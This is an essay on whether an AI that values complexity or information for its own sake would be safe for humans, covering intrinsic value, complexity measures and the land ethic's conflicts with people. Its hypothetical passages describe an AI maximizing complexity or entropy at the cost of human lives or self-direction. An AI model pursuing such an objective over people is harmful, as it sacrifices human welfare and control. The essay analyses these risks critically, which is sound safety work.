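# Would an AI that valued information or complexity for its own sake be safe for humans?

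## What it means to value information or complexity for its own sake

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own needs some standard for preferring one outcome to another. Most proposals base that standard on people, so that the AI should do what its users ask, respect human rights, or make human lives go better. A smaller group of philosophers, computer scientists and company founders has proposed standards that do not mention people. They hold that information, complexity or knowledge is good in itself, and that a machine could recognise this as well as a person could. Some of them add that such a machine would treat people well, because people are among the most complex and interesting things known.

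Valuing information or complexity for its own sake is attractive partly because people disagree about morality, and anyone who builds a moral code into a powerful AI has to choose somebody's. In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye write that the ethical systems of different cultures often contradict one another, and that people who hold them dogmatically end up in conflict. They want an ethics that any agent could adopt, including robots, software and extraterrestrials. In *Computation and Civilization*, a talk to users of high-performance computers, the IBM physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett (2013) asked whether the theory of computation could supply a "non-anthropocentric criterion" (one not centred on humans) of what civilization ought to preserve. He thought it possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people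 in practice.

Even if a formula for value doesn't mention humans, people still have to choose it. They have to decide that complexity matters more than happiness, and then which kind of complexity matters. Vidal and Delahaye accept that other definitions of complexity would lead to somewhat different ethics. Disagreements about values therefore become disagreements about definitions, which makes them harder to notice.

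### Ends and means

A thing has instrumental value when it helps bring about something else, and intrinsic value when it is worth having for its own sake. A vaccine has instrumental value, since nobody would want it if the disease died out. The philosopher G. E. Moore built his ethics on this distinction in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and complained that people often confuse the two.

Moore distinguished intrinsic from instrumental value by imagining a thing in isolation. He wrote in his later book *Ethics*, as quoted in the blog post *British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019), that a thing is intrinsically good if its existence would be good "even if it existed quite alone". A vaccine fails this test because a universe containing only a vial of it would be no better than an empty one. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore applied the test to two worlds, one as beautiful as anyone can imagine and the other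 a heap of filth, with nobody ever there to see either. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one. If he was right, some things are good without being good for anyone.

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, used a similar comparison in *The Right and the Good* (1930) to argue that knowledge is good in itself. He imagined two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where people in one understand the nature and laws of their universe far better than people in the other. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the universe with more understanding is better. Since pleasure is equal in both, the extra value cannot come from any pleasure that knowledge brings.

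Ross also held that a universe without minds contains nothing good in itself, so his argument for valuing knowledge is an argument for the existence of minds that know things. It doesn't support valuing a complicated but lifeless galaxy, which would require something like Moore's verdict on the unseen beautiful world. Both men appeal to intuition and offer no further argument to readers who don't share it. *British Ethical Theorists 0015*, by contrast, denies that anything has value in isolation and holds that the value of a state of affairs always depends on somebody's desires.

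If complexity is the only thing with intrinsic value, then human happiness is not an end in itself. People matter only to the extent that they are complex or help to produce complexity, and an AI with this value would have no other reason to protect them.

### Valuing what exists and valuing what one learns

The proposals fall into two families. In the first, the existence of complex or information-rich things is valuable, regardless of where they are or who knows about them. This family includes the land ethic, which gives moral standing to ecosystems; Luciano Floridi's information ethics; Vidal and Delahaye's ethics of organized complexity, in which the standard of value is a measure called logical depth; and a formula that Sebastian Benthall proposed for a superintelligence.

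Agents in the other family value their own learning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies mathematical agents of this sort. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward. One version pursues information gain, or how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity instead uses compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of data it already has. Programmers have built simpler curiosity-driven agents, and Elon Musk's plan for a "maximally curious" AI draws on the same idea.

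An AI that values the existence of complex things would value a forest as much after a thorough survey as before it, and would also value a forest on a planet that nobody will ever visit. An AI that values its own learning would get nothing from the unvisited forest. It would get a great deal from a forest it was studying, but less as it ran out of things to discover, and it might learn more by burning half of the trees than by leaving them alone.

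As with the forest, how the AI values people depends on what it values for its own sake. If it values complex things, people are among them, but if it values learning, people matter only as a means to learning, as subjects of study and perhaps as a source of help. Ross's view differs from both because he counted the knowledge of every mind, while a knowledge-seeking agent counts only its own.

### Maximizing a quantity and giving it weight

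An objective function is a rule that scores each outcome, and the AI tries to get the highest score it can. Suppose the score measures only complexity, and the AI can bring about either a future with 1,000 units of complexity in which people thrive or one with 1,001 units in which nobody is alive. It would choose the second, even though the difference is only one unit, because the score doesn't count what people lose.

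Someone can hold that complexity is intrinsically good without wanting that. They can give it some weight among other things, for instance with the score

S = W + λC

where W is human welfare, C is complexity and λ sets how much complexity counts. With λ at 0.01, the AI gives up one unit of welfare only for more than 100 units of complexity. This protects people while complexity comes in modest amounts. It protects them much less from an AI that could rebuild whole planets, because a large enough gain in C outweighs any fixed loss in W, however small λ is. To prevent that, a designer would need a low ceiling on what complexity can add to the score, or a rule that forbids some acts whatever the score.

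Moral philosophers are split in the same way. Moore held that an action is right when its total results will be the best possible, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* calls ideal consequentialism. Ross agreed that knowledge is good in itself but treated the duty to produce good things as one of several duties, and thought that duties to keep promises and avoid harming others can outweigh it. So two people may agree completely about what is good and still disagree about whether to sacrifice someone for it. A value that is harmless as advice to people, because they hold many others, can be dangerous if it is an AI's only objective.

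### Three measures and three strings

An AI cannot maximize "complexity" until someone defines it, and three definitions come up again and again.

Shannon entropy, named after the engineer Claude Shannon, is the average number of bits needed to report an outcome of a random source. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its results are easier to guess. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is a property of the source and doesn't measure how interesting any single result is.

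Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single objects. It is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of bits. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains that the choice of programming language matters little, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the result by at most a constant. A bigger difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers usually estimate it by compressing a file with a program such as gzip and measuring the compressed size.

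Bennett introduced logical depth because he thought Kolmogorov complexity measured the wrong thing. Roughly, the logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett treats programs as rival explanations of the string. The shortest program requires the fewest arbitrary assumptions, so it is the most plausible account of the string's origin, and its running time is the length of the most plausible history. The exact definition includes some tolerance, because otherwise a tiny change in the string could change its depth enormously. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits.

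The two measures of single strings give very different results. Three strings, each a million bits long, show the difference: all zeros, the results of a million coin flips, and the first million binary digits of pi.

| String | Entropy of its source | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | Tiny: "print 0 a million times" | Low: the program only prints |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | Almost certainly about 1,000,000 bits | Low: the program copies out its own data |
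| Binary digits of pi | 0 bits | Small: a short program that calculates pi | Probably the highest of the three |

There are so few short programs that fewer than one million-bit string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The coin flips therefore have by far the highest Kolmogorov complexity, while pi's is close to that of the zeros. Pi has the greatest logical depth, and the coin flips have as little as the zeros.

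Pi may not belong at the top. Vidal and Delahaye state that its first million digits have a large logical depth. Bennett is more careful in *Complexity in the Universe*, where he writes that the second million digits may be deep, but that this is unproven because a small, fast program for them might exist. An ordinary computer can already calculate a million digits in about a second. The programs that do this are only a little longer than the simplest, slowest ones, so pi's depth falls if the measure counts programs even modestly longer than the shortest. In practice, compressors like gzip also find no pattern in pi's digits, so an AI that used compressed file size in place of the real quantity could not tell them from the coin flips.

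An AI that tried to raise Kolmogorov complexity would have reason to replace every page of a library with random letters, because English has patterns that random letters lack. Bennett makes the same point about living things. A typical organized object contains less information than a random string of the same length, and the information it does contain reflects leftover randomness rather than organization. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an AI will look after people because they are rich in information. Logical depth avoids this problem, which is much of why it appeals to people who want to measure organized complexity, meaning rich structure that took a long process to build.

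Depth has other properties that matter if an AI values it. Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one only with low probability. Copying an object adds almost no depth, so a flask full of bacteria is hardly deeper than the single bacterium that seeded it. Aaronson and colleagues doubt that a long running time indicates complexity, because some short, fast programs produce very intricate patterns.

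### Milk in coffee

The strings discussed so far do not change. Aaronson reports in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the physicist Sean Carroll asked what happens over time. The entropy of a closed system keeps rising, yet the system seems to become more interesting for a while and then less so. The universe, for example, began as a smooth hot plasma, now contains galaxies and planets, and should end as a thin, even scatter of particles.

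Aaronson and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when a white layer sits on a black one, and at the end, when everything is brown. Partway through mixing, it has swirls and tendrils that take many words to describe. The researchers measured this with apparent complexity, the amount of information left in a picture of the cup after it is blurred so that random specks average out. The blurring matters for the final state because, as *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) points out, fully mixed coffee is as complex as it can be in fine detail, and that complexity collapses with even slight blurring.

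Their "coffee automaton" was a square grid with a 1 in each cell of cream and a 0 in each cell of coffee. In the main version, the program swapped one pair of neighbouring, unlike cells at each step. In a control version, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. The researchers compressed the full grid to estimate entropy. To estimate apparent complexity, they averaged each cell with its neighbours, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result. Entropy rose throughout, while apparent complexity rose and then fell.

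The rise turned out to be largely an illusion. Cells on the border between two shades flicker between them, which raises the measured complexity. The team had corrected for this, and the rise disappeared in the control version but remained in the main one. Days after the paper came out, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error. Aaronson explained in a blog post, also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that apparent complexity never becomes large in the main version either, and that the remaining rise probably came from border flicker the correction had missed. He stood by the general idea and the measure, but not the model. Particles that only jostle one another produce a smooth fade from white to black, with no tendrils.

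A newer simulation gives a cleaner curve but has the same limitation. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, modelled the cup as a single column, averaged 20 runs, sorted the column into 12 shades and counted the bands of colour from top to bottom. The count began at 2, climbed to 12 and ended at 1 as the cream spread and entropy rose. But 12 is just the number of shades available, and the bands form a staircase that a short program could reproduce. The result shows one kind of description getting longer and then shorter, not rich structure appearing and dissolving.

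Readers of the blog post suggested a better candidate, the Ising model, in which each tiny magnet in a grid influences its neighbours. At low temperatures in a magnetic field, the magnets all line up, and at high temperatures they point in random directions. Near one critical temperature they form patches of every size, and Aaronson judged from a picture that apparent complexity there is almost certainly large. Complexity peaks between perfect order and perfect disorder, as Carroll had in mind, although here it varies with temperature rather than time.

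An AI's goal would therefore depend on which measure it valued. Entropy keeps rising as the cream disperses, so an AI that maximized entropy would try to mix everything thoroughly, including living bodies. An AI that maximized apparent complexity would have to keep the world in a state between order and disorder and stop it from becoming fully mixed. That would be better for people, since life exists only in such a state, but the AI would not necessarily choose a state that included people.

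Apparent complexity also brings back the difficulty that a value without humans was meant to avoid, because someone has to choose the blur. Aaronson and colleagues ask who decides which details are interesting and which are incidental, and worry that results from a blur fitted to the human eye would reflect the eye. They reply that some choices are natural in physics, such as averaging over nearby points in space. That answer is reasonable for coffee, but it is much less clear what the natural blur would be for a city, where the incidental details include individual people.

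### Three tests of safety

"Safe for humans" can mean several things, and a value may deliver one without the others. Three tests keep them apart.

- **Survival:** would people go on existing?
- **Welfare:** would they fare well, by the standard of how their lives go for them?
- **Self-direction:** would they keep control of their own lives?

An AI that kept a human population the way a museum keeps a collection would meet the criterion of survival but might fail every other one. An AI that kept people healthy and content but made all their decisions would meet the criterion of welfare but fail that of self-direction. Survival also comes in degrees, since a few thousand people in a reserve is a very different outcome from eight billion people at home.

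Why a value passes the tests matters as much as whether it passes. If the value itself requires that people be safe, they stay safe when circumstances change, but if they are safe because they happen to be the best available source of complexity or new knowledge, their safety lasts only until the AI finds or builds a better one. The tests are therefore most informative for an AI too powerful for people to stop, because their safety then depends on the value alone.

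An AI that valued only the logical depth of what exists at a given moment could lose very little of what it valued when people died, provided that their bodies and records lasted. After Bennett presented logical depth at a scientific meeting, a listener asked about the complexity of a bacterial culture once the bacteria have died. Bennett answered that it is lower, but that the culture is probably still pretty deep just after death and becomes shallow again only when the bacteria have decayed into carbon dioxide, water and the like.

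## Valuing ecosystems for themselves: the land ethic and its conflicts with people

Aldo Leopold's essay *The Land Ethic* (1949) shaped much of environmental philosophy. Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager, wanted people to treat soils, waters, plants and animals as fellow members of their community. His position is a form of ethical holism, the view that a whole such as an ecosystem can have moral value beyond that of its members. A holist may think it right to kill some members for the good of the whole, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether those members could include people. Governments face a milder conflict between ecosystems and people when they fence off parks.

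### Leopold's land ethic

Leopold's essay opens with Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope because he suspected them of misbehaving while he was away. The girls were property, so the hanging raised no question of right and wrong. Over the next three thousand years, people extended ethics to more of their conduct, first to their dealings with one another and then to those with society. Leopold wrote that land was still property, as the slave girls had been, and he proposed extending ethics to it next.

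Leopold argued for that step by claiming that all earlier ethics assume the individual belongs to a community of interdependent parts. He thought ecology had shown this community to be bigger than anyone had supposed. If so, humans are ordinary citizens of the land, not its conquerors.

Leopold described land as a pyramid with soil at the bottom, then plants, insects, birds and rodents, and so on up to the large carnivores. Energy from the sun flows upward along food chains and returns to the soil through death and decay. Each carnivore needs hundreds of prey animals, which need thousands of their own prey. People share a middle layer with bears, raccoons and squirrels. Evolution has added layers and lengthened the chains, and Leopold thought that energy would not circulate normally without this complex structure. People tend to simplify it by killing the big predators and replacing a chain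 of oaks, deer and hunters with one of corn, cows and farmers.

Leopold defined the health of land as its capacity to renew itself. Damaged land usually recovers, but it is then less complex and can support fewer people, plants and animals. He thought land could be healthy without being wilderness. Western Europe had lost some of its large animals, and people had turned its swampy forests into meadows and ploughland, but its soil was still fertile and its waters still flowed. So in much of the essay, what is good for the land is also good for people.

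Leopold argued, though, that self-interest would not be enough to protect the land. In 1933 the government offered farmers in southwestern Wisconsin free labour and machinery if they adopted soil-saving practices for five years. Many accepted, but afterwards they kept only the practices that were profitable. In 1937 the state invited its counties to write their own binding rules for land use, but a decade later none had done so. Leopold also doubted that more than 5 per cent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use, so economic self-interest would give people no reason to protect the rest.

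He wanted an obligation instead. His maxim was that actions are right if they help to maintain "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong if they do the opposite. The biotic community is everything that lives in a place, together with its soil and water. The maxim has no exceptions and doesn't mention human beings.

Ecologists have since become much less sure that there is anything stable to preserve. When Leopold wrote, many of them thought nature tends towards a balance, and some compared a forest to a giant organism. Henry Gleason had argued in 1926 that such communities are only chance gatherings of species that tolerate the same moisture, soil and temperature, and his view gained ground from the 1950s. J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done most to develop the land ethic, accepted the change reluctantly. In *My Reply*, he grants that biotic communities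 lack stability and that their integrity is hard to define. He adds that human communities also have porous borders and shifting memberships, yet nobody concludes that people owe them nothing.

Callicott therefore proposed a revised maxim: it is right to "disturb the biotic community only at normal spatial and temporal scales". Violent disturbances such as tornadoes usually strike small, scattered areas, and widespread ones such as droughts come less often, but human disturbances are both widespread and constant. *The land ethic*, a later chapter by Callicott with the same title as Leopold's essay, lists industrial farming and forestry among the disturbances outside the normal range. If the new maxim were a complete account of right and wrong, it would condemn much of how eight billion people get their food. It needs another principle to determine when people may break it.

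### The last man

Leopold wrote for readers who already loved land, and he gave people who think that only humans matter little reason to change their minds. The philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) tried to give them one in a 1973 paper that Robin Attfield reprints in *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). He argued against a principle he called basic human chauvinism, which allows people to do whatever they like as long as they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably.

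Suppose that one man survives the collapse of the world and sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if possible. The principle permits this because nobody else is left to harm, but Routley thought that one need not hold unusual values to see that the man behaves badly.

Routley then varied the case to block replies. In one version, the whole last generation of people knows that radiation has made them sterile. They kill all the wild animals and fish and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps only to keep themselves from brooding on extinction. In another, the last man is an industrialist who builds cars from recyclable materials and scraps them straight away, because he likes to see output rise. In the final case, which was real, whalers were driving the blue whale towards extinction. On the chauvinist principle they did nothing wrong, since catching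 and selling whales harmed no other person.

John Passmore and Thomas Hill replied that the last man does wrong because he falls short of a human ideal, so the tree he cuts down for no reason need not have value of its own. Attfield reports that other philosophers were unconvinced, because something must explain why it is wrong to behave like a vandal. Their objection seems right, since few people would call a man wicked for wasting his last days raking gravel into different patterns.

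But the last man example doesn't show that ecosystems matter in themselves. He kills individual animals and plants, so anyone who thinks that each living thing matters can condemn him without supposing that the forest matters as well. The philosopher Donald Scherer imagined different planets to separate some of these possibilities. He saw nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying a planet called Lifeless. He thought most people would judge differently about a planet called Flora, whose organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce but can't perceive anything. These judgments support the idea that value extends beyond creatures that feel, but count against extending it to intricate lifeless things. They are therefore hard to reconcile with Moore's verdict on the beautiful world that nobody sees.

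Routley's cases of the last man and the last people also don't show how much nature counts against the interests of a farmer who needs the land. He removed all future humans from the cases so that no human interest would conflict with protecting nature, so they can show only that nature counts for something when people have almost nothing to lose.

### Ecosystems as producers

The philosopher Holmes Rolston III gave the fullest argument that an ecosystem as a whole has value, not only its members. In *Value in nature and the nature of value* (1994), he starts with individuals, arguing that animals value their own lives and plants have vital needs. He then describes species as forms of life that successive generations defend. Because all of these came out of ecosystems, he concludes that ecosystems are "able to generate value". In his view, soil taken as mere dirt has little value of its own,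 but the Earth as a home planet has what he calls systemic value, because it is the source of everything else that is valuable.

Rolston also argued that evolving ecosystems were producing value long before people existed, and he thought it parochial to suppose that one late-arriving species gives the whole process its worth.

Critics question whether producing valuable things makes an ecosystem valuable in itself. *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value* (Elliot 2005) describes their complaint that a thing's usefulness seems a bizarre basis for valuing it apart from its use. A printing press that prints great novels is useful, but if a better one came along, nobody would owe the old one anything. Rolston needed a further reason for thinking that ecosystems differ from presses. The best candidate is probably that an ecosystem is made of the animals and plants it produces,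 while a press is separate from its novels. Even so, if producing value makes an ecosystem valuable, destroying value ought to count against it, and ecosystems also produce parasites and diseases and have driven nearly all the species they ever produced to extinction.

Callicott disagreed with Rolston about where value comes from, arguing that nothing has value unless somebody values it. He thought people could still value land for itself, as most parents value their children for themselves and not for their services. His version of the land ethic therefore depends on people, or other beings, who care about the land. In *My Reply* he argues that Rolston secretly agrees with him, since Rolston defends the value of trees by saying that trees value themselves.

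Rolston also considered the objection that integrity and stability are found in organisms, not ecosystems. An animal's organs cooperate, but according to this objection there is only struggle outside its skin. Carnivores eat herbivores, young pines smother one another and black walnuts poison their neighbours. Rolston replied that the objector expects the wrong sort of order. An ecosystem has no centre or plan, he argued, but the loose struggle between its members drives new species into existence.

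The philosopher Harley Cahen made this doubt more exact by distinguishing a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do. A pot plant bends towards the light, and if somebody turns the pot, it bends back. It has this ability because ancestors that had it left more offspring, so it makes sense to say that reaching the light is good for the plant. When a forest grows back after a fire, each seedling's growth benefits only that seedling. The restored forest is a by-product of thousands of seedlings growing, just as a path across a lawn is a by-product of hundreds of people taking the short way. It only looks as though the forest is repairing itself.

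Cahen argued that only goals give rise to interests, and that an ecosystem could hardly have goals unless natural selection favoured whole communities whose members served the whole. Mainstream biology offers little support for selection of that kind. On this argument, ecosystems without goals have no interests, so people cannot owe them anything.

The argument works against anyone who says that polluting a lake wrongs it in the way a person can be wronged. It doesn't refute Callicott, whose view requires only that people value the lake, or someone like Moore, who thinks a thing can be good without being good for anyone. But it does rule out the most familiar explanation of why a thing deserves protection. *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, a reply to a statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists, says that scientists still often invoke an objective kind of intrinsic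 value, which has more moral force than the other kinds, without noticing that the term has several meanings. In contrast to Cahen, Luciano Floridi extended environmental ethics to all entities, living or not.

### Ranking individuals, people included

In *Animal Liberation* (1980), Callicott worked out what holism means for individuals, arguing against the animal liberation movement's view that every creature able to suffer deserves equal consideration. Leopold had hunted all his life and seems to have worried very little about battery hens. Callicott thought this was consistent with the land ethic, in which the good of the biotic community, rather than pain, is the measure of right and wrong.

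Individuals then rank by what they do for the whole. Shooting white-tailed deer may be a duty where there are enough of them to wreck a woodland, while the lynx deserves special care because it is rare. Honeybees have a stronger claim than rabbits, although rabbits have richer minds. It may be right to trap beavers, though they are sensitive and intelligent, so that a clear stream can keep its insects, fish and herons. Farm animals rank lowest, and Callicott compared the damage a herd of cattle does to the land to that of a fleet of off-road vehicles.

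He argued that the worth of individuals, including human individuals, is relative to their place in the whole. A deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and he wrote that environmentalists, "however reluctantly and painfully", apply the same logic to their own kind. He suggested that people, as omnivores, should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears. There are roughly a million bears in the world, so taken literally this would allow a couple of million people, at a time when there were more than four billion.

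Callicott cited similar opinions from the writer Edward Abbey, who said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wanted rescue vehicles kept out of wilderness areas even when people would die without them. Callicott suggested that the amount of misanthropy in modern environmentalism is a measure of how far it centres on nature. To show that such a system could still count as an ethic, he compared it with Plato's *Republic*, which approves of infanticide and state-run breeding for the good of the city.

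Readers took him literally. Tom Regan, a leading philosopher of animal rights, wrote in 1983 that sacrificing individuals for the good of the biotic whole was a kind of "environmental fascism". William Aiken argued a year later that, under the land ethic, human beings would have a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of their own number. Frederick Ferré and Kristin Shrader-Frechette made similar charges in the 1990s.

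*Inherit the Wasteland* points out that the word "fascism" is loose, since many ordinary laws restrict people's freedom for the sake of the environment. It also reports a distinction that Eric Katz drew in 1985. In what he called the organism model, only the biotic community counts, and its members matter as cells matter to a body. In the community model, both the whole and its individual members count. Katz thought that only the organism model led to ecofascism and that Leopold held the community model.

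Regan's charge fits the 1980 paper nonetheless. Callicott said there that culling can be a duty when a species is too numerous, that people are a species like any other, and that there were far too many people. He did not call for anyone's death, but someone who accepted only these three claims would have no reason to object to Aiken's conclusion. Callicott has since repudiated many of the paper's conclusions and written that he had been trying to distinguish concern for ecosystems from concern for suffering animals as sharply as he could.

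### Do the rules of priority follow from the land ethic?

Callicott later answered that Leopold never meant the land ethic to replace other duties. Leopold called the stages of moral history "accretions", or additions. A person who becomes a citizen of the land still has to respect human rights, just as a citizen of a republic still has duties as a son or a neighbour.

Adding duties creates conflicts between them, and Callicott admits that Leopold left no way to settle these. He offers two rules, which may be called the closeness rule and the stakes rule. Under the closeness rule, duties from older and more intimate communities take precedence over duties from newer and more impersonal ones, so people should look after their own parents before they give to charity. Under the stakes rule, duties created by stronger interests override those created by weaker interests, so parents should not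 give their own children luxuries while other children in the same town lack food. Callicott says people should apply the closeness rule first and then check whether the stakes rule confirms or reverses the result.

Callicott's main example is the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The philosopher Gary Varner had imagined a referendum on restricting logging to save the owl, a measure that would eliminate 10,000 loggers' jobs. Varner thought that anyone who put human ties first would have to vote against it. The closeness rule favours the loggers because they are fellow human beings. But the stakes rule reverses the result, because the owl faces extinction and the forest destruction, whereas the loggers would lose a kind of work, and the government can compensate and retrain them. Callicott therefore sides with the owl. He says the loggers would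 take priority if the choice were between felling millions of old trees and killing thousands of loggers.

These verdicts are reasonable and would keep people alive, but it isn't clear that they follow from the land ethic. Callicott says the rules are easy to derive from the idea that duties arise from membership in communities. The closeness rule has some connection with that idea. Callicott traces the land ethic to Charles Darwin, who thought morality began in the affection between parents and offspring and then spread to tribes and nations. This explains why people feel more for those close to them, but it doesn't show that people should give them priority. Darwin himself thought that only an artificial barrier kept sympathy from reaching all nations and races.

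The rule is also hard to apply. Callicott gives precedence to the more "venerable" community, but the biotic community is older than any human one, since people's ancestors belonged to it before there were any people. People have only recently recognized that they belong to it. Intimacy is also hard to measure. A hill farmer may have closer dealings with his valley and its animals than with strangers on another continent, but the rule has to put the strangers first if it is to protect human rights.

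The stakes rule compares how much each side stands to lose. It doesn't rely on the idea of community, so someone who believes in equal consideration for all could accept it without having heard of ecosystems. Cahen's objection also applies here, because if a forest has no interests, there is nothing to compare with a logger's interest in his job. Callicott seems aware of the difficulty, since he speaks of interests "for lack of a better word", but he doesn't explain how to measure a species' or forest's interest in continuing to exist.

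The gap matters most in cases that Callicott doesn't discuss. He calls the threatened loss of the owl and its forest the equivalent of "genocide and holocaust". He also considers a young Frenchman in the Second World War who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces, and decides that the survival of France outweighs her despair. If the survival of a whole can weigh that much, it is unclear why one person's life should always outweigh the survival of a species. The rule only requires people to compare interests, and the loggers are safe because Callicott judges human lives to be the stronger interest in their case.

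The animal advocacy group Animal Ethics argues in *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* that environmentalists who accept the culling of deer but not of people do not take their own holism seriously. Callicott can reply that people, unlike deer, belong to human communities. But then the older human ethics protects people, and it would protect them just as well without the land ethic. The rules are additions to the land ethic, much as Ross's duties to keep promises and avoid harm were additions to his belief that knowledge is good. They answer Regan's charge by making the land ethic one value among several.

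### Goats, owls and poachers

Holism has most clearly become policy in the culling of animals. On San Clemente Island, which the US Navy owns off southern California, goats brought by settlers in the nineteenth century were eating the native plants. In a case Rolston often used, officials planned to shoot about 2,000 of the goats to save three plant species, of which only a few dozen individuals survived. Animal welfare groups protested and went to court, and some goats left the island alive. By the early 1990s, when the last goats were gone, the Navy had removed roughly 29,000. In January 2023 the US Fish and Wildlife Service took four of the island's plants and a native sparrow off the list of endangered and threatened species.

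Killing goats to save plants is hard to justify under an ethic based on suffering, since plants feel nothing. The land ethic readily justifies it, because the goats were plentiful and not native, while the plants grew nowhere else. The programme also succeeded, unlike some culls.

Limits on logging did not save the spotted owl, partly because a larger relative, the barred owl, moved into its forests. Callicott's rules did not account for this. *Owl vs Owl* describes experiments in which the Fish and Wildlife Service killed barred owls, and spotted owl numbers stabilised and sometimes rose. In 2024 the service adopted a plan that could kill around 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. *Owl vs Owl* argues against such killing, provided that governments can protect old forests directly rather than by protecting an endangered bird that lives in them. On this argument, a policy aimed at whole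 ecosystems would kill fewer animals than one aimed at species.

Rolston also applied this reasoning to people, arguing in *Feeding people versus saving nature?* (1996) that saving nature should sometimes come before feeding the hungry. In a part of that chapter reproduced in the blog post *Feeding People versus Saving Nature (7)* (2010), he says that people should sometimes, regrettably, save nature even if other people die as a result. His example is the black rhinoceros, whose numbers in Africa had fallen from 65,000 to 2,500 in twenty years, mainly because of poaching for its horn. Zimbabwe had a policy of shooting poachers on sight and had killed more than 150.

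The stakes rule does not settle cases like this, which set human lives against the survival of a species. Rolston took Zimbabwe's policy as evidence that Zimbabweans do not always put people first. This evidence is weak, because a country may also defend rhinos for the tourists they attract, and states shoot robbers and smugglers without believing that money has intrinsic value.

### People outside the fence

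Rolston's chapter also argues more generally that rich societies spend money on many things while others starve, and that they guard their borders against the poor. If it is acceptable to put art or universities ahead of feeding everyone, it should be acceptable to put tigers ahead as well. He adds that wild land is often poor farmland and that population growth would soon cancel any gains from clearing it. The lecture notes *Rolston Feeding People versus Saving Nature* point out that he doesn't deny that the world could feed everyone and still do much else of value. His comparison may show that the rich are inconsistent when they object to saving tigers, but it doesn't show why the hungry should bear the burden of saving them.

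Rolston applied the argument to Chitwan National Park in southern Nepal, one of the main refuges of the Bengal tiger and the Asian rhinoceros. In *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics* (1998), he holds that the park does and should put tigers ahead of some of the desires of poor local people for development. Attfield and Andrew Brennan answered that such trade-offs are avoidable and that Rolston failed to blame the right parties for them. Ben Minteer objected to protecting nature apart from the culture of the people who live with it.

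The park has been good for its animals. Nepal's national count in 2021 found 694 rhinos there, out of 752 in the whole country. It has been worse for the people who live nearby. In *Integrating People and Nature*, Paudel uses Chitwan to argue that protected areas impose "enormous local social costs", mainly by closing off ways of making a living. A 2021 Dialogue Earth investigation, *A bittersweet conservation victory at Nepal's flagship national park*, found that the park had evicted some communities and upset the livelihoods of many others. It describes a rhino that had left the park and was eating a villager's buckwheat. Most of these people survived, but the park failed them on welfare and self-direction because they had less to live on and little say in what happened.

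The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha argued in a 1989 essay on American environmentalism, which Attfield also reprints, that the contrast philosophers draw between human-centred and nature-centred ethics does little to explain environmental damage. He blamed militarisation and overconsumption by rich countries and by rich people in poor ones. He thought exporting the American ideal of wilderness made matters worse. India's Project Tiger set up reserves by moving villagers out, and it mainly benefited conservationists and well-off tourists. Guha called this a direct transfer of resources from the poor to the rich.

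Nobody knows how many people have lost their homes in this way. Charles Geisler and Ragendra de Sousa estimated in 2001 that protected areas had displaced between 900,000 and 14.4 million people in Africa. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the assumed population density before the parks existed. In 2006, Dan Brockington and James Igoe reviewed the published evidence on evictions worldwide and found it too patchy for a reliable total. Many evictions happened under colonial governments that kept poor records. Researchers also disagree about whether to count people who kept their houses but lost their grazing, or people who live in parks where the law forbids it but have never been removed.

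Some removals are recent, such as those of the Maasai, cattle herders in northern Tanzania. In 1959 the colonial government moved Maasai out of what is now Serengeti National Park and promised they could live in the neighbouring Ngorongoro Conservation Area. In June 2022 Tanzania marked out 1,500 square kilometres of grazing land at Loliondo, beside the Serengeti, as a game reserve. Police fired on protesters and injured dozens, and a police officer died. The government has also been moving residents out of Ngorongoro to a village about 600 kilometres away. It calls the moves voluntary, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the government had cut back schools and clinics to make people leave and planned to move more than 82,000 by 2027. After large protests in August 2024, President Samia Suluhu Hassan promised two commissions, one on the land disputes and one on the relocations, and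 they began work in early 2025.

The land ethic is not to blame for all of this. Tourism and trophy hunting bring Tanzania a great deal of money, and officials who remove people to make room for them may not value ecosystems for their own sake. Guha likewise complained that in India some people gained at the expense of others. Still, when a state decides that a landscape is worth more without its residents, the people it removes tend to be poor and to have little power to refuse.

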